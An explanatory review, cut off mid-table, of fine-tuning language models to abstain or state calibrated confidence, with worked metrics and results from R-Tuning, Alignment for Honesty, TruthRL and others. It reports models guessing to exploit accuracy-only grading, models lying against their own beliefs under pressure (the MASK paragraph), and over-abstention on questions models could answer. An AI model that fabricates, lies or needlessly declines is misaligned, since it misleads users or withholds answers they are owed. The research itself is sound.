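# Fine-tuning language models for truthfulness and calibrated abstention: measured effects

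## What is being trained, and how is success measured?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. During pretraining, the model learns to imitate a very large body of text. During post-training, developers then adjust it, usually into an assistant that follows instructions. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, and one use is to make the model more reliable about facts.

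The defect at issue is fabrication, in which a model presents a specific false statement as fact. Most papers call this hallucination. It is easy to produce. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

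One aim of fine-tuning is abstention, which means declining to answer when the model lacks the knowledge, as in "I don't know". *Know Your Limits*, a research survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, also uses the term for refusals of unsafe requests. The training methods overlap, but users can't learn what the model knows from a safety refusal.

Calibrated confidence is a finer-grained aim. The model gives an answer and states the probability that it is correct. It is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. Readers can then decide how much confidence they need before relying on an answer, and a doctor checking a dose can set a different threshold from a student checking a film's release year.

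Neither device suits long answers well. A biography may contain dozens of claims, some correct and some invented, and a model that declines the whole request withholds the correct ones too. The aim is to avoid fabrication in each claim, for instance by leaving out details the model cannot support. Long answers are also much harder to grade. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short questions with one indisputable answer each, and left open whether better behavior on short questions carries over to long texts.

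To meet all of these aims, a model has to better match what it asserts to what it has already learned, but it doesn't have to learn any new facts.

### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, which makes those answers more probable. To teach abstention, researchers typically start by asking the model many questions and comparing its answers with reference answers to sort the questions into known and unknown. They then write training examples that give the right answer to each known question and "I don't know" to each unknown one.

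In preference training, the trainer marks one of two answers to a question as better, and an algorithm such as direct preference optimization (DPO) makes that answer more probable relative to the other. The trainer can rank "I don't know" above a fabricated answer when the model doesn't know the answer, and the right answer above "I don't know" when it does. The second kind of pair discourages the model from declining questions it can answer. Wen and colleagues describe two research groups that found supervised training made models decline too much and used DPO to correct this.

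Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model makes its own attempts at each question, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Correctness-only reinforcement learning, which papers call RLVR, gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An abstention therefore gets the same score as a wrong answer, and Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this encourages overconfident guessing. A three-way reward gives a right answer the most, an abstention less and a wrong answer the least. Researchers can also reward the model for stating its confidence accurately.

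All of this concerns factual reliability. Deliberate lying is a different failure, and progress on one is poor evidence of progress on the other. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, count a model as lying when its statement contradicts its own belief, which they identify by asking about the same fact in neutral terms. A model that gives the same false answer when asked neutrally is inaccurate but not lying. Across the 27 models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier, accuracy tended to rise with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60).

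### Sorting the outcomes

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 40 correctly and 60 incorrectly. After fine-tuning, it answers 36 correctly and 18 incorrectly, and declines the other 46. Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, falls from 40% to 36%. The wrong-answer rate, the share of all questions answered incorrectly, falls from 60% to 18%. Most people would accept that loss of accuracy in exchange for so many fewer wrong answers.

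The totals do not reveal which questions the model now declines, and for that one has to go back to its behavior before training. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, lay the outcomes out in a table whose rows are the questions that the original model got right (known) and wrong (unknown). Here is one way of filling it that agrees with the totals above:

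| | Answered rightly | Answered wrongly | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 known questions | 36 | 2 | 2 |
| 60 unknown questions | 0 | 16 | 44 |
| All 100 | 36 | 18 | 46 |

The two known questions that the model now declines are cases of over-abstention, because it would have answered them correctly. The over-abstention rate is usually given as a share of known questions, which here is 5%. As a share of all abstentions, it is about 4%. The two known questions that the model now gets wrong are a different kind of damage, because it lost correct answers without becoming more cautious. A paper that reports only the drop in accuracy does not separate over-abstention from these new errors.

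An and Xu leave blank the cell for unknown questions answered correctly, but training does produce such answers. When they trained Llama3-8B-Instruct with their own method, accuracy on the benchmark that supplied the training data rose from 48.8% to 59.4%, which is possible only if some formerly wrong answers became right. These gains can hide losses on known questions. If training had turned six unknown questions into right answers, the same total of 36 right answers would mean that the model no longer answered ten known questions correctly, and all ten could be cases of over-abstention.

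The line between known and unknown is less sharp than it looks in the table. A question that a model answers correctly on three tries out of ten can fall in either row, depending on how the researchers sampled. Some papers also define the rows differently. Wen and colleagues use human labels to decide whether a question calls for abstention, which makes sense for questions that nobody could answer but is a poor measure of what a particular model knows.

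Measures with the same name can be calculated differently. Abstention recall, for example, is meant to capture how often a model declines to answer when it should. An and Xu would divide the 44 correct abstentions by the 60 unknown questions and get 73%. Wen and colleagues would add the known questions answered wrongly to the denominator and get 71%. The gap is small here, but it widens if training makes a model forget much of what it knew.

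Papers also differ in what they count as declining. The SimpleQA grader marks an answer wrong if it contradicts the reference answer, even if the model hedges. An and Xu have the model follow its answer with "sure" or "unsure", and they count every "unsure" as an abstention, although the user still sees the answer. A hedged wrong answer could therefore count as wrong under SimpleQA's grading and as an abstention under An and Xu's.

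### One set of answers, three hallucination rates

"Hallucination rate" has no standard denominator. For the example of 100 questions, three common choices give these figures:

| Wrong answers as a share of | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 60% | 18% |
| questions attempted | 60% | 33% (18 of 54) |
| questions not answered correctly | 100% | 28% (18 of 64) |

All three denominators are in use. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, uses all questions. Wei and colleagues report "correct given attempted" for SimpleQA, which is 67% in the example, so 33% of attempted questions are answered wrongly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) use the questions not answered correctly in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 expert-level questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis. They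 also grade some answers as partly correct and include those in the denominator.

The share of attempted questions that a model gets wrong measures the risk of believing a given answer. Dividing wrong answers by all questions not answered correctly instead measures how the model behaves when it lacks the answer, and can make it look more reliable. In November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% on AA-Omniscience, among the lowest, with an accuracy of 16%. It therefore got about 22% of all questions wrong, more than it got right. Of its answers that were clearly right or wrong, about 58% were wrong, so a reader who took 26% as the risk of believing a given answer would underestimate that risk by more than half.

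Papers and leaderboards seldom state the denominator next to a rate, so comparing results across sources requires the raw counts of right, wrong and declined responses. No single rate is enough to judge a model, because one that declines every question has a wrong-answer rate of zero. AA-Omniscience's main score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, gives such a model 0, which Jackson and colleagues note would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested.

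### Measuring stated confidence

Three measures are standard when a model gives a numerical confidence for each answer. All three require that confidence and a judgment of whether the answer was right or wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy in groups. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

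ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

The Brier score is the mean of (q − y)², where q is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on how answers rank by confidence. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes it as the proportion of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

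These measures can disagree sharply. Take a model that answers all 100 questions and gets 40 right, and vary only the confidence it states:

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on every answer | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 40% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 70% on 50 answers (35 right), 10% on the other 50 (5 right) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| 90% and 30% on those same two groups | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

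A model that is right 40% of the time can earn a perfect ECE by stating 40% confidence in every answer, but this doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn of this problem in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, and *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives it as a reason to report AUROC alongside ECE. AUROC, however, does not detect confidence that is uniformly too high. The last two rows of the table both have an AUROC of 0.81, although one model overstates its confidence by 20 points on every answer.

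The Brier score catches both faults because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

and the first term on the right vanishes only at q = p. The other term is the price of uncertainty that remains even with perfectly stated confidence. It makes Brier scores awkward to compare between models of different accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% scores 0.09, well below anything in the table, without being able to tell its good answers from its bad ones. A fall in the Brier score after training may therefore reflect more right answers rather than better self-assessment, and it should be read together with accuracy and AUROC.

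Small differences in ECE deserve little weight. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the estimate is statistically biased and changes with the choice of bins, which papers rarely justify. Damani and colleagues use ten bins, while *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* uses a smoothed variant without bins.

A model's confidence can be measured by the probability it assigns to the words of its answer, the percentage it states in the text, or how often it gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly, as Wei and colleagues did 100 times per question. A model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and badly calibrated on another. Chatbot users see only the text, so stated confidence is the most practically relevant measure.

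### When is an answer worth giving?

How sure should a model be before it answers? That depends on what a wrong answer costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering brings an expected

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points, against 0 for declining. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, leaves p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, and this simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore pays exactly when p exceeds t, the confidence threshold.

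A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer puts the confidence threshold for answering at 0.5, a penalty of 3 puts it at 0.75, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues, who propose this scoring, print a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but their formula gives 3.) More generally, if a right answer earns R points, an abstention A and a wrong answer W, the threshold is (A − W)/(R − W). Correctness-only reinforcement learning gives abstentions and wrong answers the same reward, so the threshold is zero.

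Scored this way, the example of 100 questions looks quite different from one penalty to the next:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold t | Before training | After training | Declining everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 36 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −20 | 18 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −140 | −18 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −500 | −126 | 0 |

Training made the model worse only for users who barely mind errors; the two versions break even when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 0.1. The trained model is also no use to someone who needs 75% certainty, because only two thirds of its attempted answers are right. For anyone whose threshold is above two thirds, it does worse than never answering. A model trained only to answer or decline uses a threshold that someone else chose. Calibrated confidence would help a more cautious user, provided that it also separated right answers from wrong ones, because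 the user could keep only the best-supported answers.

### Why accuracy grading rewards guessing

Plain accuracy is the case t = 0. A wrong answer loses no points, so an answer with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. OpenAI gives the example of a model that does not know someone's birthday. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so over thousands of such questions a model that guesses outscores one that says "I don't know". More generally, Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model's beliefs, under a grader that awards 1 for a correct response and 0 for everything else, including abstentions.

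They then looked at ten widely used benchmarks, including the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine grade in this all-or-nothing way and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, scores responses on a scale but may still rate "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains fabrications. They argue that developers who train and select models to do well on such tests are selecting for guessing. Among OpenAI's own models, for example, o4-mini was slightly more accurate on SimpleQA than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it abstained far less often and gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

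Changing the scoring rule can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA in 2024, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% wrongly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly, answered 36.1% wrongly and declined the rest. GPT-4o ranks higher on accuracy, but if a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, it scores −22.6 points per 100 questions and Claude scores −7.2.

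Some scores that seem to discourage guessing leave much of the incentive to guess in place. SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions. With c right answers and a attempts on N questions, it is 2c/(N + a), and one more attempt raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds half the current score. The trained model in the example has an F-score of 47%, so it gains from guessing whenever its chance of being right is above about 23%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest a fixed penalty for wrong answers instead.

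Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to penalize wrong answers and to state the confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. If the model is told t, answering only when its probability of being correct, p, exceeds t is the best policy at every threshold. If it isn't told, any level of caution will be too much for some graders and too little for others. The incentive to guess follows from the scoring arithmetic, but how much of today's fabrication it explains is an empirical question that a proof and a count of benchmarks can't settle.

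Grading explains why guessing survives post-training. The wrong guesses themselves have an earlier origin, and Kalai and colleagues trace them to pretraining, where they would arise even if the training text contained no errors. Their argument turns the model into a classifier. A pretrained model assigns a probability to every candidate statement, so one can label a statement valid if its probability lies above a certain cutoff and false otherwise. They show that the rate at which the model generates false statements is at least

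2 × (the classifier's error rate) − (valid statements ÷ false statements) − δ

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart, at that cutoff, from those of the training text. For birthdays the middle term is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. So wherever nothing in the data separates true statements from false ones, the model will generate false ones.

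Rare facts are the clearest example. No pattern links a person to a birthday, so a model that hasn't seen the date in training can only guess. A statistical estimate due to Alan Turing uses the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample to approximate the chance that the next observation will be new. The share of facts that appear once in the training text therefore indicates how many facts the text lacks. A model that imitates the text still states birthdays for little-known people at the usual rate, even when it has no basis for them. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The theorem assumes that facts are arbitrary and that each can be written in only one way, so it suits dates and identifiers better than more structured knowledge.

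The bound applies only to pretrained models that are calibrated in the sense that their probabilities match those of their training text. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else would never fabricate, though it would imitate human writing poorly. Calibration of stated confidence is a separate property, which a model can keep even if it loses the first kind. Fine-tuning can make a model imitate less and decline more, as long as the reward or the examples favor declining.

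## How far do supervised "I don't know" examples cut wrong answers?

Training a model on "I don't know" examples can remove most wrong answers on questions like those in the training data, but it usually removes many right answers too. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model this way, and it answered 6% of the test questions wrongly, compared with 33% after ordinary fine-tuning. It also answered fewer questions correctly, 38% compared with 67%. The trade-off differs considerably in other experiments, and much of the difference comes from how researchers decide which questions a model "knows".

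### The relabelling recipe

R-Tuning tests the model on each training question, sorts the questions into known and unknown, relabels the unknown ones with "I don't know" or a similar phrase, and fine-tunes the model on the result. Most later work follows this pattern.

Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to give the reference answer to every question. Zhang and colleagues argue that this teaches the model to guess when it doesn't know the answer. Relabelling changes the target answer for those questions. The hope is that the model already has some internal sign of whether it knows an answer, and that training links this sign to the words "I don't know".

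For that to work, the labels have to come from the model being trained. Two models of similar size know different things, so labels made for one would train the other to decline questions it can answer and answer questions it can't. The second model's own knowledge would be a poor guide to those labels. It could still learn, without any self-knowledge, that some kinds of question, such as those about obscure films, tend to be labelled "I don't know".

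### R-Tuning's results

Zhang and colleagues asked the model each training question once and labeled the question unknown if the answer was wrong. They then tried two kinds of training target. The padding variant kept the right answer to every question and added "I am sure" or "I am unsure", so the model still trained on all the reference answers and could express doubt while giving an answer. The replacement variant trained the model to abstain by replacing the answer to each unknown question with one of 16 phrases, such as "It is not known".

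They trained OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B on ParaRel (5,575 short questions about facts such as a person's birthplace or native language) and separately on MMLU (2,448 exam questions with four options). For the replacement variant, they report how many questions each model chose to answer and how many of those it got right. Converted into shares of all test questions, on the same subjects as the training data, the results look like this:

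| Test and model | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, 13B | none | 42% | 58% | 0% |
| | ordinary fine-tuning | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| | replacement | 38% | 6% | 56% |
| MMLU, 13B | none | 41% | 59% | 0% |
| | ordinary fine-tuning | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| | replacement | 24% | 18% | 57% |
| MMLU, 7B | none | 27% | 73% | 0% |
| | ordinary fine-tuning | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| | replacement | 4% | 5% | 90% |

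The ParaRel model was clearly selective about which questions it answered, and did not just answer fewer. Before training, the 13B model got 42% of all the questions right, but 79% of the ones it would later answer. These figures imply that after training it still answered about 83% of its known questions, an over-abstention rate of about 17%. On MMLU, the same calculation gives over-abstention rates of 43% for the 13B model and 85% for the 7B model, which abstained too often to be of much use.

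From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy on the questions the models answered was 83%, 86% and 87% on ParaRel, and 22%, 46% and 57% on MMLU. The smallest, a 3B model, scored below the 25% expected from random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions. It had also been near chance before training, so the questions labeled "known" were mostly lucky guesses and the labels reflected little real knowledge.

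The size of the benefit on ParaRel depends on the baseline. Compared with the untrained model, replacement reduced wrong answers by 53 points and right answers by 3. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it reduced both by 28 points, so it is better only if avoiding a wrong answer matters more than giving a right one. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised accuracy by 25 points, so the model could have learned to answer many of the "unknown" questions. Some of that gain may come from format, since the graders looked for the reference answer only in the first few words of the output. Either way, the labels describe the model before training changes it.

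For the padding variant, Zhang and colleagues ranked answers by the model's confidence and computed average precision, which is high when right answers rank above wrong ones. On MMLU, the 13B model's average precision rose from 52% with ordinary fine-tuning to 69%. In the other five comparisons on familiar subjects, the gain was less than one point. They also sorted questions without reference answers, by asking each one ten times and marking the half with the most varied answers as unsure. This did better than sorting by correctness in four of six cases, so the consistency of a model's answers may be as good a guide to what it knows as one graded attempt.

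### Rightful and excessive abstention

*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) scores rightful and excessive abstention separately. Its prudence score is the share of unknown questions that the trained model declines, excluding any it now answers correctly. Its over-conservativeness score is the over-abstention rate.

They sampled ten answers per question from Llama-2-Chat-13B and trained it on 8,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. They counted a question as known if at least one of the ten answers was right. Besides basic relabelling, they tried starting the answer to each known question with a phrase such as "I'm fairly confident that", chosen by how many of the ten samples were right. Their "multisample" variant turns every sample into a training example, so a question with nine right samples and one wrong one contributes nine answers and one abstention.

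| Llama-2-Chat-13B on TriviaQA | Prudence | Over-abstention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Prompt permitting "I don't know" | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 71.5% |
| Basic relabelling | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Relabelling with confidence phrases | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

Basic relabelling beats the prompt on both scores. More caution alone would have raised both, improving one and worsening the other, so the trained model must be better at distinguishing known questions from unknown ones. Still, it gave a wrong answer to about half of the unknown questions that it hadn't learned to answer. The multisample variant cut that to about a third, but it also declined more known questions.

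The effect of prompting also varied widely with model size. The same instruction made the 7B version decline 62% of its unknown questions and 37% of its known ones, while the 70B version declined 18% and 5%. Training with confidence phrases gave much steadier results, with the three sizes declining 51% to 59% of their unknown questions and 7% to 11% of their known ones.

The multisample model declined 15.9% of its known questions, or about 12% of all questions, yet its accuracy fell by only 5 points. New right answers may explain part of the gap. Yang and colleagues also count a response as accurate if it contains the right answer, even alongside a statement that the model can't answer.

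Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, ran a similar experiment with a much stricter definition of a known question. They sampled ten answers per TriviaQA question from Llama-2-7b-chat and counted a question as known only if all ten were right. The model knew 45% of the 11,313 test questions. After supervised training, it answered 28.6% of the test questions correctly and 6.0% wrongly. It rightly declined 46.2% and needlessly declined 19.2%, an over-abstention rate of 43% among known questions.

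That experiment compared training with a prompt telling the model to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know the answer. The prompted model gave more right answers (37.4% of responses), but only 29.6% of its responses were correct abstentions. The remaining third were wrong answers or needless abstentions, compared with a quarter after training.

To reduce the over-abstention, Cheng and colleagues trained a model on half of the relabelled questions, sampled its responses to the other half, and applied DPO with preference pairs for both known and unknown questions. Correct answers rose to 39.3%, while correct abstentions fell to 38.6%. Wrong answers and needless abstentions together fell from 25.2% to 22.1%, so preference training did more than make the model answer more often.

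They also tested what happens with another model's labels. Each row below shows the same Llama model, trained on the same questions, with labels from a different source:

| Source of the labels | Right | Rightly declined | Needlessly declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat itself | 28.6% | 46.2% | 19.2% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.4% | 50.7% | 27.7% | 3.3% |
| Baichuan2-7B-chat | 8.9% | 53.1% | 36.4% | 1.7% |

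With Baichuan's labels, the model almost never gave a wrong answer, but it declined to answer 81% of the questions it knew. This fits the argument for using a model's own labels, but the sets labeled by other models also contained more "I don't know" targets, and Cheng and colleagues note that this alone makes a model decline more. A fairer comparison would use the same share of these targets in every set.

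### How the cut-off for "unknown" changes the result

These experiments disagree about what an unknown question is. R-Tuning uses one wrong answer, Cheng and colleagues use any wrong answer among ten, and Yang and colleagues require ten wrong answers out of ten. Other rules are possible, such as five wrong out of five or even 256 out of 256. If the samples are independent, the chance that a question ends up among the unknown ones is easy to work out:

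| Chance that any one answer is right | 1 of 1 wrong | Any of 10 wrong | 5 of 5 wrong | 10 of 10 wrong | 256 of 256 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 10% | 90% | 100% | 59% | 35% | 0% |
| 1% | 99% | 100% | 95% | 90% | 8% |

Each labelling rule in effect sets a confidence threshold, the chance of being right at which a question is equally likely to be labelled for answering or for declining. The threshold is 93% under the rule of Cheng and colleagues and 7% under that of Yang and colleagues, or about 0.3% if the second rule uses 256 samples instead of ten. A question the model gets right half the time is therefore almost always labelled for declining under the first rule and for answering under the second. The first rule suits a user for whom a wrong answer does about 14 times as much harm as a right one does good,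 while the second, with ten samples, suits a user who barely minds errors. A trained model won't follow these thresholds exactly, but its training examples push it towards them.

This probably explains much of the gap between over-abstention of 43% in one experiment and about 10% in the other, although the amount of training also differed. It also means "rightful" abstentions under the strict rule include questions the model gets right nine times out of ten. Yang and colleagues measured 69% accuracy on TriviaQA for the untrained 7B model, using a different grader. If that figure is roughly comparable, the strict labels reduced the share of questions answered correctly by about 40 percentage points, a much larger loss than the over-abstention score reflects.

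Both groups also varied the cut-off. Yang and colleagues found that a stricter cut-off raised both prudence and over-abstention. Cheng and colleagues found that it reduced right answers but increased rightful abstentions by more, so the sum of the two, which they call the truthful rate, rose. They conclude that a strict cut-off makes the model more truthful. Part of the rise may come from the definition, because a stricter cut-off marks more questions as unknown and so counts more abstentions as rightful.

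A user can also choose how cautious the model should be after training. Cheng and colleagues combined the training sets for all ten cut-offs and put a number before each question to indicate how readily the model should answer. The resulting model could be cautious or bold as instructed, and its truthful rate was slightly higher than that of models trained separately for each cut-off.

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) examines the cut-off in the most detail, drawing five answers per question from Llama 3.2-3B. On HaluEval, a set of general-knowledge questions, the model got all five answers wrong for 48% of questions and at least one wrong for 88%. Grading by exact word matching put the all-wrong share at 67%, because it rejected right answers that were worded differently. In a check of 500 responses, exact matching agreed with a human judge 63% of the time on HaluEval, while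 a language model grader agreed 93% of the time. Models trained on the exact-match labels flagged 25% of their right answers as unsure, compared with 11% for models trained on the language model's labels.

That work also proposes an alternative to R-Tuning. The method adds an "I don't know" marker after the reference answer only when all five sampled answers are wrong, and it weights each example by how well the model knows the fact. A question with no correct samples counts one-sixth as much as a question with five. On HaluEval, this method flagged 11.4% of the model's correct answers as unsure, while a re-run of R-Tuning flagged 50.2%.

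The new method leaves many more wrong answers unflagged than R-Tuning does, which undercuts its apparent large advance. Calculated from the rates in *What Models Know, How Well They Know It*, unflagged wrong answers make up about 31% of all questions for the new method and 7% for R-Tuning. Unflagged right answers make up 26% and 15%. If each unflagged right answer adds a point and each unflagged wrong answer subtracts one, R-Tuning scores 8 points per 100 questions and the new method scores −4. R-Tuning also scores higher on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but lower on the science questions of SciQ, 27 to 31. On HaluEval, the new method separates right from wrong answers somewhat better, but it mostly changes how readily the model answers without a flag.

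### Abstention one token at a time

All of these methods label whole questions. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, work at the level of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model predicts one by one. Their method, Seal, adds a special "reject" token to the vocabulary. When the model's top choice differs from the next token of the reference answer, training moves part of the target probability to the reject token:

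share moved = 0.5 × (1 − probability of the reference token ÷ probability of the top choice)

If the model gives the reference token a probability of 10% and its top choice 40%, the reject token's share of the training target is 37.5%, and the reference token gets the other 62.5%. Another term penalizes probability on the reject token when the model's prediction is right. The model's predictions during training determine the labels, so the labels change as the model learns and no separate sorting step is needed.

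In the main experiments, Seal never declines to answer. It compares several candidate answers and favors those that had little probability on the reject token as they were generated. For Llama-3-8B on PopQA, a test with many questions about obscure subjects, accuracy was 39.0%, against 32.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 33.2% without fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues report their gains relative to ordinary fine-tuning, which had lowered accuracy. Across three models and four short-answer tests, Seal beat ordinary fine-tuning every time but was less accurate than the original model in 7 of the 12 cases, so much of its benefit comes from limiting the damage that fine-tuning does.

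The reject token carries information about what the model knows. In a sample of 500 PopQA questions, its probability was below 10% for three quarters of the known questions, and it was among the top three predictions for 78% of the unknown ones. Huang and colleagues also let the model produce the token, and replaced the answer with a refusal when it did. With this method, Seal answered more known questions correctly and declined more unknown ones than R-Tuning did.

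### A weak result on river questions

The worst result comes from *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025), which mainly proposes a filter that checks each claim against a database before the user sees it. For comparison, they also tested abstention training. They replaced wrong answers with "I don't know" in a set of 17,726 questions about rivers in the United States and fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on the result. Of the model's abstentions, 56.7% were appropriate, and it abstained on 63.7% of the questions where it should have. Its accuracy was 8.6%, compared with 16.7% for the model before fine-tuning on a smaller set of questions.

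Ackermann and Emanuilov call 56.7% barely better than chance and conclude that such training teaches phrasing rather than the limits of a model's knowledge. But chance would be 50% only if half of the questions called for abstention. The untrained model got 83% of its questions wrong, so if abstaining is appropriate whenever the model would be wrong, abstaining at random would be appropriate about 83% of the time. Ackermann and Emanuilov instead define appropriate abstention as declining a claim that the database doesn't support, which depends on what the database contains rather than on what Gemma knows.

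The training itself also seems to have gone badly. Ackermann and Emanuilov trained a companion model on right answers to the entire dataset, and it then got only 8.5% of 17,725 questions right. Its accuracy on the training material had roughly halved, which suggests a fault in the set-up, and each condition had only one run. The subject was a poor choice too. They put random guessing at 20%, so Gemma was below chance from the start, much like the 3B model on MMLU. When a model knows almost nothing about a subject, there are hardly any known questions to contrast with the unknown ones.

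## What changes when reinforcement learning rewards abstention?

Reinforcement learning scores each kind of response the model produces, so nobody has to decide before training which questions it should decline, as they must for supervised training. With a reward for abstaining, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's wrong answers fell from 53% to 21%, while its right answers fell by only one percentage point. But the outcome depends heavily on how the reward compares with the model's ability. The same reward made a 2-billion-parameter model decline 78% of the questions in a medical test.

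### Learning from a group of attempts

The experiments below all use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes several responses to the same question, a grader scores them, and the algorithm converts each score into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Limits on the size of each update, and usually a penalty for drifting from the original model, keep the changes gradual.

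Suppose the model makes four attempts at a question, one "I don't know" and three wrong answers. A two-way reward gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. All four attempts score −1, which is also the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. (Using 0 instead of −1 would change nothing, because the formula removes the difference.)

A three-way reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The average reward is now −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The abstention therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 ÷ 0.43 = −0.58. The model becomes more likely to abstain on this question and others like it.

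Adding right answers to the group changes the picture:

| Four attempts, three-way reward | Each right answer | The abstention | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 abstention, 3 wrong | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 right, 1 abstention, 2 wrong | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 2 right, 1 abstention, 1 wrong | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

These rewards favor abstaining on a question when the model's wrong answers outnumber its right ones, and discourage it when the reverse is true. This matches the confidence threshold of 0.5 that the formula for t gives for these rewards. If training improves the model until it answers a question correctly more than half the time, the rewards stop favoring abstention on that question, whereas a label fixed in advance would stay the same.

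When every attempt in a group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that group, whatever the reward. Training therefore does not push a model that never says "I don't know" towards saying it, or a model that always says it back towards answering. Both problems occur in the experiments.

### TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of the +1, 0, −1 reward. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG, Natural Questions, and two sets that require combining several facts, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. They then repeated the experiment with retrieved documents for the model to read. The prompt always allowed "I don't know", and a larger Llama model graded the answers.

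For comparison they applied ordinary fine-tuning, R-Tuning, the two-way reward and RLKF, an earlier reinforcement learning method for teaching models to decline unknown questions. Averaged over the four sets, without retrieval, the results were:

| Training | Llama: right | wrong | declined | Qwen: right | wrong | declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
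| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| RLKF | 24.9% | 34.7% | 40.4% | 16.5% | 39.1% | 44.4% |
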